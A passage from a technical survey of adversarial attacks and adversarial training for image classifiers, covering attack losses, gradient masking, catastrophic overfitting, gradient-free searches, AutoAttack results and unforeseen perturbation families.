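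The margin loss was the most effective on 12 networks, cross-entropy on 4 and DLR on 3. An evaluator who chooses one loss in advance will therefore overestimate the robustness of some models, even if the perturbation family, budget and number of steps stay the same.

### Starts and targets

A gradient search can get stuck at a low local maximum of its objective, depending on where it starts. Random starts give it several chances, and the evaluator counts the attack on an image as successful if any run succeeds. But a random start in pixel space changes the model's scores very little, for the same reason that random noise rarely fools a classifier, so the runs may all end at the same local maximum.

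Output-diversified initialization, which Tashiro, Song and Ermon proposed in 2020, chooses starting points that produce varied model outputs. The attacker draws a random weight between −1 and 1 for each class and takes a few steps that raise the weighted sum of the class scores, wᵀz. PGD then starts from the resulting picture. One run may start with an unusually high score for "ship" and another with an unusually high score for "frog", although both pictures lie within the same budget.

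Attackers can also vary the goal. For each wrong class t, they run a separate targeted search that raises z_t − z_y, and they keep any perturbation that causes an error, so the runs together form an untargeted attack. The plain margin loss always targets the wrong class that currently has the highest score. A run with a fixed target keeps going toward its class even when another one looks closer at first, so it may find an error that a search with the margin loss would miss. Schwinn and colleagues cite earlier work in which targeting each class was usually more effective than a single untargeted run. But it takes a lot of computation, with 9 runs per picture on CIFAR-10 and 999 on ImageNet.

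Some evaluators choose a single target instead. The least-likely-class attack targets the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability on the clean image, so anyone with the model can predict the target. *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models* (2019) draws the target class at random for its ImageNet tests. ImageNet contains many dog breeds, and an untargeted attack may only change the prediction from one breed to a similar one, which makes for a less meaningful comparison, according to the paper. However, a single random target is harder to hit, so the same model looks more robust than it does under an untargeted attack.

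### Untargeted attacks end in few classes

Some wrong answers come up far more often than others. Schwinn and colleagues averaged their networks' errors under Auto-PGD with the DLR loss. Of the pictures first classified as cars and then misclassified under attack, 60% were labeled trucks. For planes, the most frequent error was "ship", at 45%. Cats were labeled dogs about a third of the time. Most of these pairs look alike or share a background, such as the sky and water behind planes and ships.

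These averages roughly measure how predictable the wrong answer is. Someone who knew only the original class and always guessed the most common error for that class would be right for about 38% of the successful attacks, compared with 11% for a random guess among the nine wrong classes. Knowing the particular model and picture as well should make the guess more accurate. Still, the attacks turned every class into every other class at least occasionally.

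Which pictures fail is also partly predictable. Apart from the two networks with almost no robustness, all 17 networks got the same 2,471 of the 10,000 test pictures wrong under attack and the same 3,319 right. Birds, cats, deer and dogs made up much of the group that all 17 got wrong.

Schwinn and colleagues suspected that the narrow range of wrong answers was a weakness of the attacks, and designed a new loss, called Jitter, to widen the search. It first brings all models onto a common scale:

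ẑ = softmax(10 · z/‖z‖∞)

It then measures how far these rescaled probabilities are from the right answer Y, a list with 1 for the right class and 0 elsewhere, after adding random noise n to the outputs:

L = ‖ẑ + n − Y‖₂

The gradient of this distance gives every class a weight, and fresh noise changes the weights at each step. The search therefore leans toward different wrong classes as it proceeds. (Once it has found an error, Jitter also divides the loss by the size of the perturbation, to make the perturbation smaller.)

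| Network | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR | Jitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and Rinard | 52.33% | 47.78% | 21.33% | 7.54% |
| Wong and colleagues | 45.83% | 45.95% | 47.05% | 44.49% |
| Ding and colleagues | 50.13% | 51.07% | 51.29% | 47.85% |
| Pang and colleagues | 61.62% | 55.44% | 56.28% | 54.48% |
| Gowal and colleagues, with extra data | 65.69% | 63.75% | 63.92% | 63.31% |

(Accuracy under attack, so lower means a stronger attack.)

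Jitter was the strongest of the four losses on all 19 networks. On 16 of them, its lead over the next best was one percentage point or less, so the older losses were nearly as effective on most of these models. On every network, a single Jitter run of 100 steps also did more damage than a DLR attack given more computing time, with five starts of 200 steps each.

It is less certain how much of this comes from the wider search. On the network by Jin and Rinard, rescaling the scores alone cut accuracy from 52.34% to 18.29%, and adding the noise then cut it from 18.13% to 7.54%. So on the network where Jitter gained most, rescaling contributed more than the variety added by the noise. Schwinn and colleagues show the wider spread of wrong answers for only one network, by Ding and colleagues. On that network, the DLR attack had no success on the classes "car" and "truck", while Jitter produced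 many more combinations of original and wrong class.

That network's average margin loss, measured along a straight line from the clean picture to the altered one, began to rise at once with cross-entropy attacks. With Jitter, it stayed almost flat near the clean picture and rose only later. The gradient at the clean picture therefore gives little reason to try the directions of Jitter's perturbations, although a gradient search found them.

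### A dial between an attack and random noise

All the attacks so far look for a perturbation that works, without asking whether its neighbours work too. Rossolini (2026), in *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, measures this with a number κ that acts as a dial between an attack and pure noise. Let δ be the perturbation that an attack has found and v = δ/‖δ‖₂ its direction. Rossolini draws

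ξ = κv + z

where every entry of z is independent noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. He then rescales the result so that it is exactly as large as the original attack:

η = ‖δ‖ₚ · ξ/‖ξ‖ₚ

At κ = 0 the attack direction plays no part and η is pure noise. As κ grows, η approaches δ. The directional perturbation risk is the probability that the model misclassifies the result:

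R(κ) = Pr[ C(x + η) ≠ y ]

Rossolini estimates the risk from 256 draws per image and averages it over the images. A high risk at low κ means that the attack points to a broad region of errors, because noise that leans only slightly in that direction often causes an error. If the risk is high only at large κ, the errors lie in a narrow cone around the attack direction.

One can translate κ into an angle. The noise z has a length of about √d, where d is the number of input values, and the shift κv has length κ. The expected cosine between η and the attack direction is therefore about κ/√(d + κ²). An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, which gives:

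| κ | Expected cosine with the attack | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 90° |
| 5 | 0.013 | 89° |
| 19.7 | 0.051 | 87° |
| 100 | 0.25 | 76° |
| 388 | 0.71 | 45° |
| 1,000 | 0.93 | 21° |

The third row is κ* = d^(1/4), the reference value Rossolini uses to compare attacks. For CIFAR-10 it is about 7. It is far below √d, where the shift becomes as long as the noise, but large enough to have a measurable effect. To support this choice, he tests whether the pictures most at risk at a given κ are also most at risk under pure noise. The two rankings agree well at small κ and diverge quickly as κ increases. At κ* the agreement is still fairly high but starting to drop. Rossolini calls κ* a convenient reference point and says that his conclusions do not depend on its exact value.

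#### An attack that looks for broad regions of error

Rossolini also built an attack to find perturbations with a high risk at low κ. This directional noisy attack (DN) works as follows:

1. Set the altered picture equal to the clean one and the momentum to zero.
2. In the first round, there is no attack direction yet. Add ten different random perturbations from within the budget to the clean picture, and compute the gradient of the loss at each of the ten results.
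3. In every later round, take the current perturbation δ and its direction v. Draw ten noise vectors centred on κ_adv · v, rescale each to the size of δ, add them to the clean picture one at a time, and compute the ten gradients there.
4. Add up the ten gradients, normalise the sum, and add it to the momentum.
5. Move the altered picture a small step along the momentum.
6. Clip the result to the budget and to the range from 0 to 1, and start the next round.

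The attack runs for ten rounds and computes 100 gradients in total. PGD takes the gradient at the altered picture, while DN averages it over noisy neighbours. The setting κ_adv controls how close these neighbours are to the altered picture. At very large values they coincide with it, and the attack becomes much like PGD. Rossolini uses 100 for ImageNet, which puts the neighbours about 76 degrees from the current direction. With κ_adv at 200, the attack did worse at low κ. With κ_adv at 0, where every neighbour is pure noise, it was the weakest at high κ.

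The table gives the results for ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. PGD-5 and PGD-20 are PGD with 5 and 20 steps. The PGN attack adds noise at every step and favours flat regions of the loss.

| Attack | Success rate | Risk at κ* | κ at which the risk reaches 0.25 | Cosine at that κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DN | 99.5% | 0.178 | 26 | 0.07 |
| FGSM | 90.9% | 0.144 | 33 | 0.08 |
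| MI-FGSM | 100% | 0.118 | 37 | 0.09 |
| PGN | 100% | 0.080 | 52 | 0.13 |
| PGD-5 | 100% | 0.036 | 135 | 0.33 |
| PGD-20 | 100% | 0.031 | 165 | 0.39 |

PGD-20 fools the network on every picture, but noise biased slightly toward its perturbations almost never does. FGSM fails on one picture in eleven but has more than four times PGD-20's risk. The same pattern appears on the three other ImageNet networks and on two CIFAR-10 networks in the appendix. In Rossolini's figures, DN has the highest risk at κ* in every configuration but one, though he states that it does in all of them. The exception is a vision transformer under an ℓ2 budget of 1.0, where FGSM reaches 0.062 and DN 0.061, a difference that means little with 2,000 test pictures.

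Rossolini attributes PGD's low figures to the narrow cones of error it finds. FGSM may do better because it follows the gradient at the clean image, while PGD's final direction is often far from that gradient. At κ*, a perturbation retains only a small part of the attack, which has little effect unless the loss rises steeply from the start. Under an ℓ2 budget, about 5% of the attack's length remains along its direction. Under ℓ∞, even less remains, because the rescaling fits the largest of 150,528 noise values to the budget and leaves a typical value at about a fifth of the budget. For FGSM, this leaves roughly 1% of the original step. Rossolini did not measure the cosine with the gradient, so the gradient explanation is untested.

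The figures don't make PGD a worse test of robust accuracy, since a single harmful perturbation, however rare, is enough to lower it. On ResNet-50, PGD-20 gives the tighter bound. The risk instead concerns faults that might occur without an attacker. Rossolini also tried up to 700,000 random perturbations per picture and counted a picture as lost if any of them caused an error. The error rate still stayed well below that of the attacks, except at large budgets.

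When the perturbations are close to random noise, the model's confidence gives some warning of errors. At κ = 5, most high-risk pictures were ones the model had classified with low confidence. From about κ = 50, the high-risk pictures also included ones it had classified with high confidence.

Rossolini tested six ordinary pretrained networks and no adversarially trained ones, so his results don't show whether adversarial training widens or narrows the regions that these attacks find. Olivier and Raj's sparsity measurements on adversarially trained networks don't show this either, because sparsity is not the width of the region around a given attack.

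### When unpredictability helps an attacker

If an attacker draws each perturbation against a finished model at random from a mixture, the expected loss is an average over the perturbations in that mixture. An average can't exceed its largest member, so at least one perturbation does as much damage as the whole mixture, and the attacker could use that one every time. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) prove this in general in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*. It holds even for a model that picks its answer partly at random, as long as its probabilities stay fixed.

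Random starts are still useful against a fixed model because they help an imperfect search find a good perturbation. Once the search has found one, the attacker gains nothing by varying it. The same applies to an evaluator testing a finished network. Unpredictability helps in itself only when the defender can respond to the attack.

Meunier and colleagues illustrate this with points on a number line. Half of the points belong to class −1 and lie at 0. The others belong to class +1 and lie at −1 or 1 with equal probability. The attacker may move each point by at most 1. The defender has two classifiers. Classifier A answers "+1" only to the left of −1/2, and classifier B only to the right of 1/2. Each misclassifies a quarter of the points without an attack and all of them under attack.

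If the defender tosses a coin between A and B, the attacker can still move every point of class +1 to 0, where both classifiers are wrong. But a point that starts at 0 has to go either left, which fools only A, or right, which fools only B, so the error rate falls to 3/4. If the attacker always moves these points right, a defender who finds out can switch to A permanently and reduce the error rate to 1/2. The attacker can prevent this by tossing a coin for each of these points, because A, B and any mixture of the two are then wrong on 3/4 of all points. Neither side can now gain by changing only its own strategy, so the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

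The example depends on the defender having only these two classifiers, because a classifier that always answers "−1" would be wrong on only half of the points under any attack.

Meunier and colleagues also prove a general result for bounded losses that meet a mild continuity condition. If both sides may randomise, an attacker who must commit to a strategy before seeing the classifier can force the same expected loss as one who moves second. The attacker generally needs randomness to do this when moving first, but never when moving second.

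According to the summary by Balcan and colleagues, Pinot and colleagues showed in 2020 that no equilibrium, or stable outcome, exists when the classifier and the attacker are both deterministic. Pinot and colleagues assumed that the attacker leaves an input alone if the attack would not change the model's answer.

Balcan and colleagues drop that assumption and reach a different conclusion for linear classifiers. They treat adversarial training as a game of alternating turns, in which the attacker finds the worst perturbation for the current model and the defender then fits a new model to the perturbed data. For example, a feature might average 0.01 in class +1 and −0.01 in class −1, with a perturbation budget of 0.02. If the model gives this feature a positive weight, the attacker lowers it by 0.02 in class +1 and raises it by 0.02 in class −1. The averages become −0.01 and 0.01, so the next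 model gives the feature a negative weight. The attacker then shifts the original values in the opposite directions, the averages become 0.03 and −0.03, and the weight turns positive again. Training never converges if the data has enough such features.

This attack is entirely predictable, which helps explain the failure. The shift depends only on the class and the sign of the previous model's weight, so the perturbation carries information about the right answer, and the next model learns to rely on it. In a simulation with 2,000 weak features and one reliable feature that is right 70% of the time, alternating training produced a model with 100% accuracy on clean data and 0% under attack.

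The remedy in this game is a fixed attack rather than a random one. Balcan and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists in which the attacker shifts each weak feature by exactly its own average. The feature then averages zero in both classes, so it is useless and the model gives it no weight. This shift is often smaller than the budget allows, but the attacker loses nothing by using less, because a feature without weight can't change the model's answer. The defender can also reach a robust model by updating the worst-case perturbation as the weights change during fitting, instead of fitting a new model to a frozen attack. In the simulation, this gave 70% accuracy both with and without an attack.

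The proof assumes that each side of the game finds its best response in full, but deep networks usually take only one small training step per batch before the search for perturbations starts again. When Balcan and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate handwritten zeros from ones, alternating training with a single step per round had about the same robust accuracy as the alternative. A second step lowered it by about ten points and a third by almost twenty. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) argues more broadly that existing equilibrium analyses of adversarial training cover only toy cases, such as linear models with normally distributed features. Experiments are still needed to determine whether a deep network trained on predictable attacks withstands only those attacks.

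## Does adversarial training hold when the attacker stops trusting the gradient?

No gradient attack is more predictable than FGSM, and a network trained on it may resist little else. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) trained a CIFAR-10 network that correctly classified 86.7% of test images under FGSM and none under PGD. Both attacks searched the same perturbation set, ℓ∞ noise of up to 8/255, so the search method accounts for the whole difference. Networks trained on PGD hold up much better, usually losing a few percentage points when only the search method changes.

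### How a gradient can mislead the attacker

Gradient masking is a state in which harmful perturbations exist but the gradient does not lead to them. Suppose the attacker controls a single number t, which starts at 0 and may go anywhere from −1 to 1, and the loss is

L(t) = 3 + 3t³ − 0.2t

The highest loss in this range is 5.8, at t = 1. At t = 0, however, the slope is −0.2, so the loss rises very slightly to the left. An attacker who relies on that slope goes the wrong way:

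| Search | Where it ends | Loss there |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 3.0 |
| FGSM with a step of 1 | −1 | 0.2 |
| PGD from t = 0 with steps of 0.25 | back and forth between −0.25 and 0 | 3.0 |
| PGD from a random start | 1 in about 43% of runs, otherwise near −0.15 | 5.8 or about 3.0 |

FGSM lowers the loss here, although its purpose is to raise it. The gradient at t = 0 is correct, but it gives the slope of the loss only very close to the starting point.

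A defence can also lack a useful gradient by design. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call this obfuscated gradients and distinguish three causes. Some defences contain an operation without a usable derivative, such as rounding. Others transform the picture at random, so each gradient reflects only one of the possible transformations. Still others run a network many times in a row, and the gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes on the way back through the runs. Of nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, seven relied on one of these effects. Athalye and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of the seven, and broke six completely and one partly.

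They also list five signs that a gradient attack is failing for this reason:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- An attack without access to the network succeeds more often than one with full access.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some pictures.
- Random sampling finds errors where gradient attacks find none.
- A much larger budget hardly raises the success rate.

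The list may not catch every case, as they acknowledge.

### One-step training rewards a misleading gradient

Adversarial training can produce a masked gradient without anyone designing it. When the trainer uses FGSM, training lowers the loss at the one point that FGSM returns. A flexible network can achieve this in two ways, as Tramèr and colleagues point out. Its loss can be low throughout the perturbation set S, which is the aim, or it can be low at the FGSM point and high elsewhere:

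L(θ, x + δ_FGSM, y) ≪ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)

Tramèr and colleagues call the second solution a degenerate minimum and compare it to reward hacking, where a system scores well on its formal objective in a way its designers did not intend. The training objective gives this solution the same score as true robustness. Training can reach it because the parameters determine both the network's predictions and the gradient that the attack uses, so training can lower the loss by weakening the attack.

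They found the effect in a version of Inception v3 that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on a one-step attack aimed at the least likely class. This attack reached 19% of the loss that an iterative attack reached on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on the trained version. The average gradient was larger on the trained version, 0.17 against 0.10, so the loss around the pictures had not simply become flat.

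The perturbations themselves had also become weaker. Those computed on the trained network gave an undefended Inception v4 an error rate of 31.1%, compared with 39.2% for those computed on the ordinary network. If the trained network had only learned to resist one-step perturbations, the ones computed on it should have harmed other networks as much as before.

Changing the search then undid most of the apparent robustness. All the attacks below use an ℓ∞ budget of 16/256:

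| Search used against the trained Inception v3 | Error rate |
|---|---|
| No attack | 22.0% |
| One gradient step, as in training | 26.6% |
| One gradient step computed on Inception v4 | 36.3% |
| Strongest of 20 attacks transferred from other networks | 40.8% |
| Two gradient steps | 58.3% |
| One random step, then one gradient step | 64.8% |

The last two attacks differ only in their first step, which uses half the budget in both. A random first step did more damage than one along the gradient, so the gradient at the clean picture was worse than no guidance. On the ordinary Inception v3, the gradient step did more damage, with 86.3% for two gradient steps and 80.0% for the random start.

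As a remedy, Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training, which takes some of the training perturbations from other, fixed networks, so the network being trained cannot weaken them. An Inception v3 trained this way had an error rate of at most 34.0% under the transferred attacks, compared with 40.8% for the earlier network. A larger network trained this way came first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition in which attackers had no access to the defences. The method helped little against an attacker with full access to the network, as error rates under iterative attacks and the attack with a random first step stayed close to those of the earlier network.

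### Catastrophic overfitting

A network can also be robust for a while and slip into this state later. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, gave the name catastrophic overfitting to a sudden collapse in which accuracy under PGD drops to zero. In the run by Andriushchenko and Flammarion it came around epoch 23, an epoch being one pass through the training pictures:

| | Before the collapse | After the collapse |
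|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Cosine between gradients within S | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The cosine in the last row compares the gradient at the clean image with the gradient at a random point in the perturbation set. When it is near 1, the loss is almost linear within that set, and a single step finds nearly the worst perturbation. Until the collapse, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% higher than under FGSM. Afterwards, the two gradients were almost perpendicular. Testing only with FGSM would have shown robustness doubling when the model had actually lost it.

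The network overfits to the attack here, which is a separate problem from overfitting to the training images. In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), accuracy under FGSM rose sharply on both training and test images, while accuracy under PGD fell on the test images. The same collapse occurred with another one-step attack, so it is not specific to FGSM.

The collapse can also happen in a shallow network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced it in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters, small enough to inspect. One filter had turned into a variant of the Laplace filter, an edge detector that strongly amplifies fine noise, and its weights had grown much larger than those of the other filters. Even slight random noise switched on many of the units behind it, which changed the gradient. Setting this filter to zero raised the cosine between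 the gradients with and without noise from 0.08 to 0.71, about its value before the collapse. They could not trace the collapse to particular filters in deep networks.

### Whether noise prevents the collapse, and why

Wong and colleagues found a cheap remedy, which is to start the single step from a random point of the perturbation set. They trained several CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 and tested each with 50 steps of PGD and ten restarts:

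| Training method | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean picture | 0.00% |
| FGSM from the previous batch's perturbation | 42.37% |
| FGSM from a random point, step of 8/255 | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random point, step of 10/255 | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random point, step of 16/255 | 0.00% |
| PGD with seven steps | 50.69% |

Stopping plain FGSM training before the collapse also preserved some robustness, but accuracy under PGD was only 38.86%, and accuracy on unaltered images fell from 85.18% to 71.14%.

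Wong and colleagues argued that a random start helps by making the training perturbations more varied. Plain FGSM moves almost every value by exactly ε, up or down, so training lacks the smaller changes that a random start supplies. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by pushing every value of their PGD training perturbations to +ε or −ε. The network was as robust as with ordinary PGD training (50.64% against 50.48%), so the smaller changes were not necessary.

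Their own explanation is that the random start makes the perturbation shorter, because the program clips whatever sticks out of the budget. With a step of size α, the average ℓ2 length is at most

√d · √( ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε) )

For α = 1.25ε this comes to about 0.89 ε√d, as if every value had moved by 7/255 instead of 8/255. The linear approximation works better over shorter distances. If length is what matters, a smaller step without any randomness should do equally well, and it did. FGSM training with a step of 7/255 reached 45.35% under PGD, compared with 45.60% for the random start. (They stopped both runs early.)

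This also means the random start only moves the problem to larger budgets. In their experiments, it extended the range in which FGSM training works from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 accuracy under PGD was zero again. Longer training can also cause the collapse. *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021) reports it around epoch 30 for plain FGSM and around epoch 180 for a method called FAST-FGSM.

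Andriushchenko and Flammarion therefore added a penalty to the training loss, GradAlign, that acts on the gradient directly:

average of 1 − cos( ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y) )

where η is random noise within the budget. The penalty is zero when the gradient points the same way at both places. It prevented the collapse even at 32/255, but made training about three times as slow as plain FGSM training, since the program has to differentiate the gradient itself.

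de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, got similar results at a third of that cost, and in a way that the explanation from length does not predict. Their method, N-FGSM, works as follows:

1. Add random noise of up to 2ε to every value of the picture.
2. Compute the gradient at the noisy picture.
3. Take a full FGSM step of size ε from there.
4. Train on the result without clipping it back to the budget.

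A pixel value can end up as far as 3ε from the original, and the typical change is roughly 1.5ε. These perturbations are longer than those of plain FGSM, yet the networks did not collapse. De Jorge and colleagues plotted the loss around the pictures and found it about as smooth as with GradAlign, so they suggest that strong noise has the same effect as GradAlign's penalty. Perturbation length therefore can't fully explain the collapse, although a shorter step does help plain FGSM.

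Training with more gradient steps helps, but two steps are not always enough. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also saw training collapse with two-step PGD, though at larger budgets than with FGSM. On ImageNet, plain FGSM training did not collapse at 2/255, 4/255 or 6/255, while FGSM with a random start collapsed after three epochs at 6/255. They did not have the resources to repeat those runs, so this reversal may be due to chance.

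### Searches that do without the gradient

PGD easily exposes a collapsed network because it recomputes the gradient after every step. But PGD still relies on gradients, so a subtler kind of gradient masking might cause it to fail too. An evaluator can check for this with searches that don't use gradients.

Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), which Uesato and colleagues turned into an attack, estimates a slope from the loss at two points. It draws a random list v of plus and minus ones and computes

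ĝ = v · [ L(x + cv) − L(x − cv) ] / (2c)

for some distance c. The attack averages this over many draws of v, moves the picture a small step along the average, clips the result to the budget and repeats. What sets it apart from PGD is that c has a definite size. In the example with the single number t, the estimate at t = 0 is 3c² − 0.2. For a tiny c it is negative, like the gradient. Once c exceeds 0.26 it is positive, and the search heads for t = 1.

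Where the loss is linear, SPSA recovers the gradient, apart from sampling noise. With n draws and d inputs, the cosine between its estimate and the true gradient is about 1/√(1 + d/n). For a linear classifier with 10,000 inputs, that is 0.10 after 100 draws and 0.71 after 10,000. Apart from this noise, the estimate differs in direction from the gradient only where the loss curves within the distance c. SPSA also takes many more runs of the network than computing the gradient does.

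Square Attack searches at random instead of estimating the gradient. It picks a square patch at a random place in the image, shifts the colours inside it as far as the budget allows, and keeps the change only if the scores move toward an error. The squares shrink as the search goes on. The attacker needs the network's class scores but not its parameters.

Decision-based attacks start from a misclassified picture and work back toward the original, using only the network's predicted label. Each query yields so little information that these attacks tend to need a large number of them.

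In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on another network and then tries it on the target. The attack's strength depends on how similar the two networks are, so a failed transfer attack is weak evidence that the target is robust. Uesato and colleagues describe a defence whose accuracy hardly changed under transferred perturbations, although a better search reduced it to 0%.

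With SPSA among their tools, they retested five published defences:

| Defence | Data and budget | Accuracy in the original kind of test | Accuracy under stronger searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75% | below 10% |
| High-level guided denoiser | ImageNet, 2/255 | 75% | 0% |
| Random transformations | ImageNet, 2/255 | 36% | below 1% |
| Transformations without a derivative | ImageNet, 2/255 | 15% | 0% |
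| Adversarial training with PGD | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 47% | below 47% |

Four defences lost nearly everything. For the adversarially trained network by Mądry and colleagues, the new bound was barely different from the old one.

### What the four parts of AutoAttack add

Running such a battery of attacks by hand takes skill because an evaluator can get each attack's settings wrong. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, Croce and Hein combined four attacks with fixed settings into AutoAttack, which counts an image as a failure if any of the four fools the network.

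Two of the parts are versions of Auto-PGD, which starts with a large step of 2ε and checks its progress at set intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the highest loss so far has stopped improving, it halves the step and resumes from the image with the highest loss. One version raises the cross-entropy. The other uses a variant of the DLR loss and targets the nine highest-scoring wrong classes one at a time. The third part, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses the boundary to a target class, again for nine classes. The fourth is Square Attack with 5,000 queries per image.

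The table shows how six of the more than 50 tested networks fared. The budget is 8/255 or 0.031 (nearly the same) in ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on MNIST:

| Network | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 55.28% | 53.10% | 53.45% | 59.43% | 53.08% | 56.43% |
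| Wong and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 45.90% | 43.22% | 43.74% | 53.32% | 43.21% | 46.06% |
| Wang and Zhang, CIFAR-10 | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% | 66.9% |
| Xiao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% | 89.62% |

On the CIFAR-10 network by Mądry and colleagues, the other three attacks together fool the network on only 24 of the 10,000 test pictures that the targeted version of Auto-PGD doesn't already break. On a network trained with TRADES, a widely used variant of adversarial training, they add only two pictures. Square Attack alone is six to nine points weaker than the best gradient attack on both networks, which suggests that their gradients are a reasonable guide to harmful perturbations.

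The network by Xiao and colleagues shows why the ensemble still needs an attack that doesn't use gradients. FAB fooled it on none of the pictures it had classified correctly, and Square Attack lowered its accuracy almost twelve points further than the best gradient attack did. A gradient-free attack outperforming gradient attacks is the second of Athalye and colleagues' warning signs.

Wang and Zhang's network, trained with a form of adversarial training that uses fewer and larger steps, failed differently. Its reported robust accuracy of 66.9% would have put it ahead of every other CIFAR-10 network in the table. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, gave almost exactly the same figure, so an evaluator who distrusted the gradient and ran only that attack would have confirmed it. FAB and the targeted version of Auto-PGD, which use gradients and aim at one class at a time, each fooled the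 network on about two and a half times as many images as Square Attack did.

### What networks trained on PGD lose

Athalye and colleagues' survey indirectly supports adversarial training. Of the nine defences it examined, the two that did not rely on obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training. Attacks on Mądry and colleagues' network succeeded on some images, but no more often than its creators had reported, and they had already tested for all five warning signs of obfuscated gradients.

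But a weak search during training can spoil the method. Thermometer encoding, another of the nine defences, replaces each pixel value with a list of on-off values, a step that has no useful gradient. Its designers combined it with adversarial training, using a search they had built for such lists. Under the stronger attack by Athalye and colleagues, the resulting network was considerably less robust than the one by Mądry and colleagues, which used no encoding.

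Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test 25 CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255. For 16 of them, robust accuracy was within six points of the reported figure, and for the other nine it was 11.5 to 40 points lower. The gap between the two groups fits the idea that a defence either masks the gradient or does not. But the drops have several causes, since each defence's designers had chosen their own attack and some had tested only part of the images. Schwinn and colleagues later isolated the effect of the loss by changing only that in Auto-PGD, which lowered the robust accuracy of Gowal and colleagues' stronger network by 2.4 points.

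MNIST is an exception. Square Attack beat both versions of Auto-PGD by two points on the network by Mądry and colleagues, and by more than five on one by Jang and colleagues. On all nine MNIST networks, Square Attack alone gave a lower accuracy than the original papers reported. Tramèr and colleagues note that MNIST digits are almost purely black and white, and that rounding every pixel to one or the other gives similar robustness without adversarial training. This may explain the exception, because a network that has learned something like this rounding barely reacts to small changes, so its gradient would be close to zero over much of the perturbation set.

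Transfer attacks seem to be a smaller threat to these networks. In *RobustBlack*, a benchmark of attacks on ImageNet defences, the highest success rate against the strongest defence was 12.5%, even with an attack adapted to robust targets. *The Defense That Attacks* (December 2025) seems to conflict with this, because it found that attacks built on one robust network could fool another. But it allowed larger changes to the images and trained its networks with a method that takes less compute, so they were probably easier to fool than the leading defences.

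Researchers know how much further a perfect search would lower measured accuracy for only a few networks. Wong and colleagues used mixed-integer programming, an exact but very slow method, to compute the true robust accuracy of two small MNIST networks at a budget of 0.1. The network trained on PGD had 97.66% accuracy under PGD attack, and its true robust accuracy was 96.7%. For the network trained on FGSM with random starts, the figures were 97.53% and 96.8%. Croce and Hein cite a similar case at a budget of 0.3, where accuracy was 93.96% under AutoAttack and a mathematical proof guarantees at least 93.32%. On these networks, a perfect search would lower accuracy by less than one more percentage point.

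Wong and colleagues could not run the exact method on networks for larger datasets. For the CIFAR-10 network by Mądry and colleagues, better searches have lowered robust accuracy from the 47% first reported to 44%, and an undiscovered search could lower it further. A network that collapsed during one-step training loses all its apparent robustness when the evaluator replaces FGSM with PGD.

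## Does adversarial training hold against other kinds of change?

Networks trained on PGD keep most of their robust accuracy when the evaluator changes only the search, but much less when the evaluator also changes the perturbation family. A network trained on pixel noise of up to 8/255 did not encounter warped pictures, fog or shifted colours in training, so these families are unforeseen. Adversarial training usually still protects better than ordinary training against unforeseen families, but the gain is uneven, and training harder against one family sometimes lowers accuracy against others.

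### How the other families work

Most of these families follow one recipe, which Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019) describe in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, the paper behind a benchmark called ImageNet-UA. A function A produces the altered picture from the original, x, and a list of settings, δ:

x′ = A(x, δ), with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

For pixel noise, A adds δ to the picture. For snow, δ holds the brightness of each snowflake. The budget then limits these settings rather than the pixel values, so a small δ can change many pixels by a lot.

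| Family | What the attacker sets | Norm that limits the settings |
|---|---|---|
| Elastic warp | how far each pixel moves, smoothed so that neighbours move together | ℓ2 |
| Colour shift | hue, saturation and brightness across the picture, smoothed | ℓ∞ |
| JPEG-space noise | the numbers that the JPEG format uses to encode small blocks of the picture | ℓ∞ |
| Fog | the parameters of an algorithm that draws random fog | ℓ∞ |
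| Snow | the brightness of individual snowflakes | ℓ2 |
| Gabor noise | the strength of small striped patterns scattered over the picture | ℓ∞ |

(The norms are those of the benchmark's 2023 version.)

Rotation and translation together need only three numbers, an angle and two shifts, so an evaluator can try a grid of them. The other families have far too many settings for a grid search. An elastic warp of a 224 by 224 picture, for example, needs two numbers for each pixel, or about 100,000.

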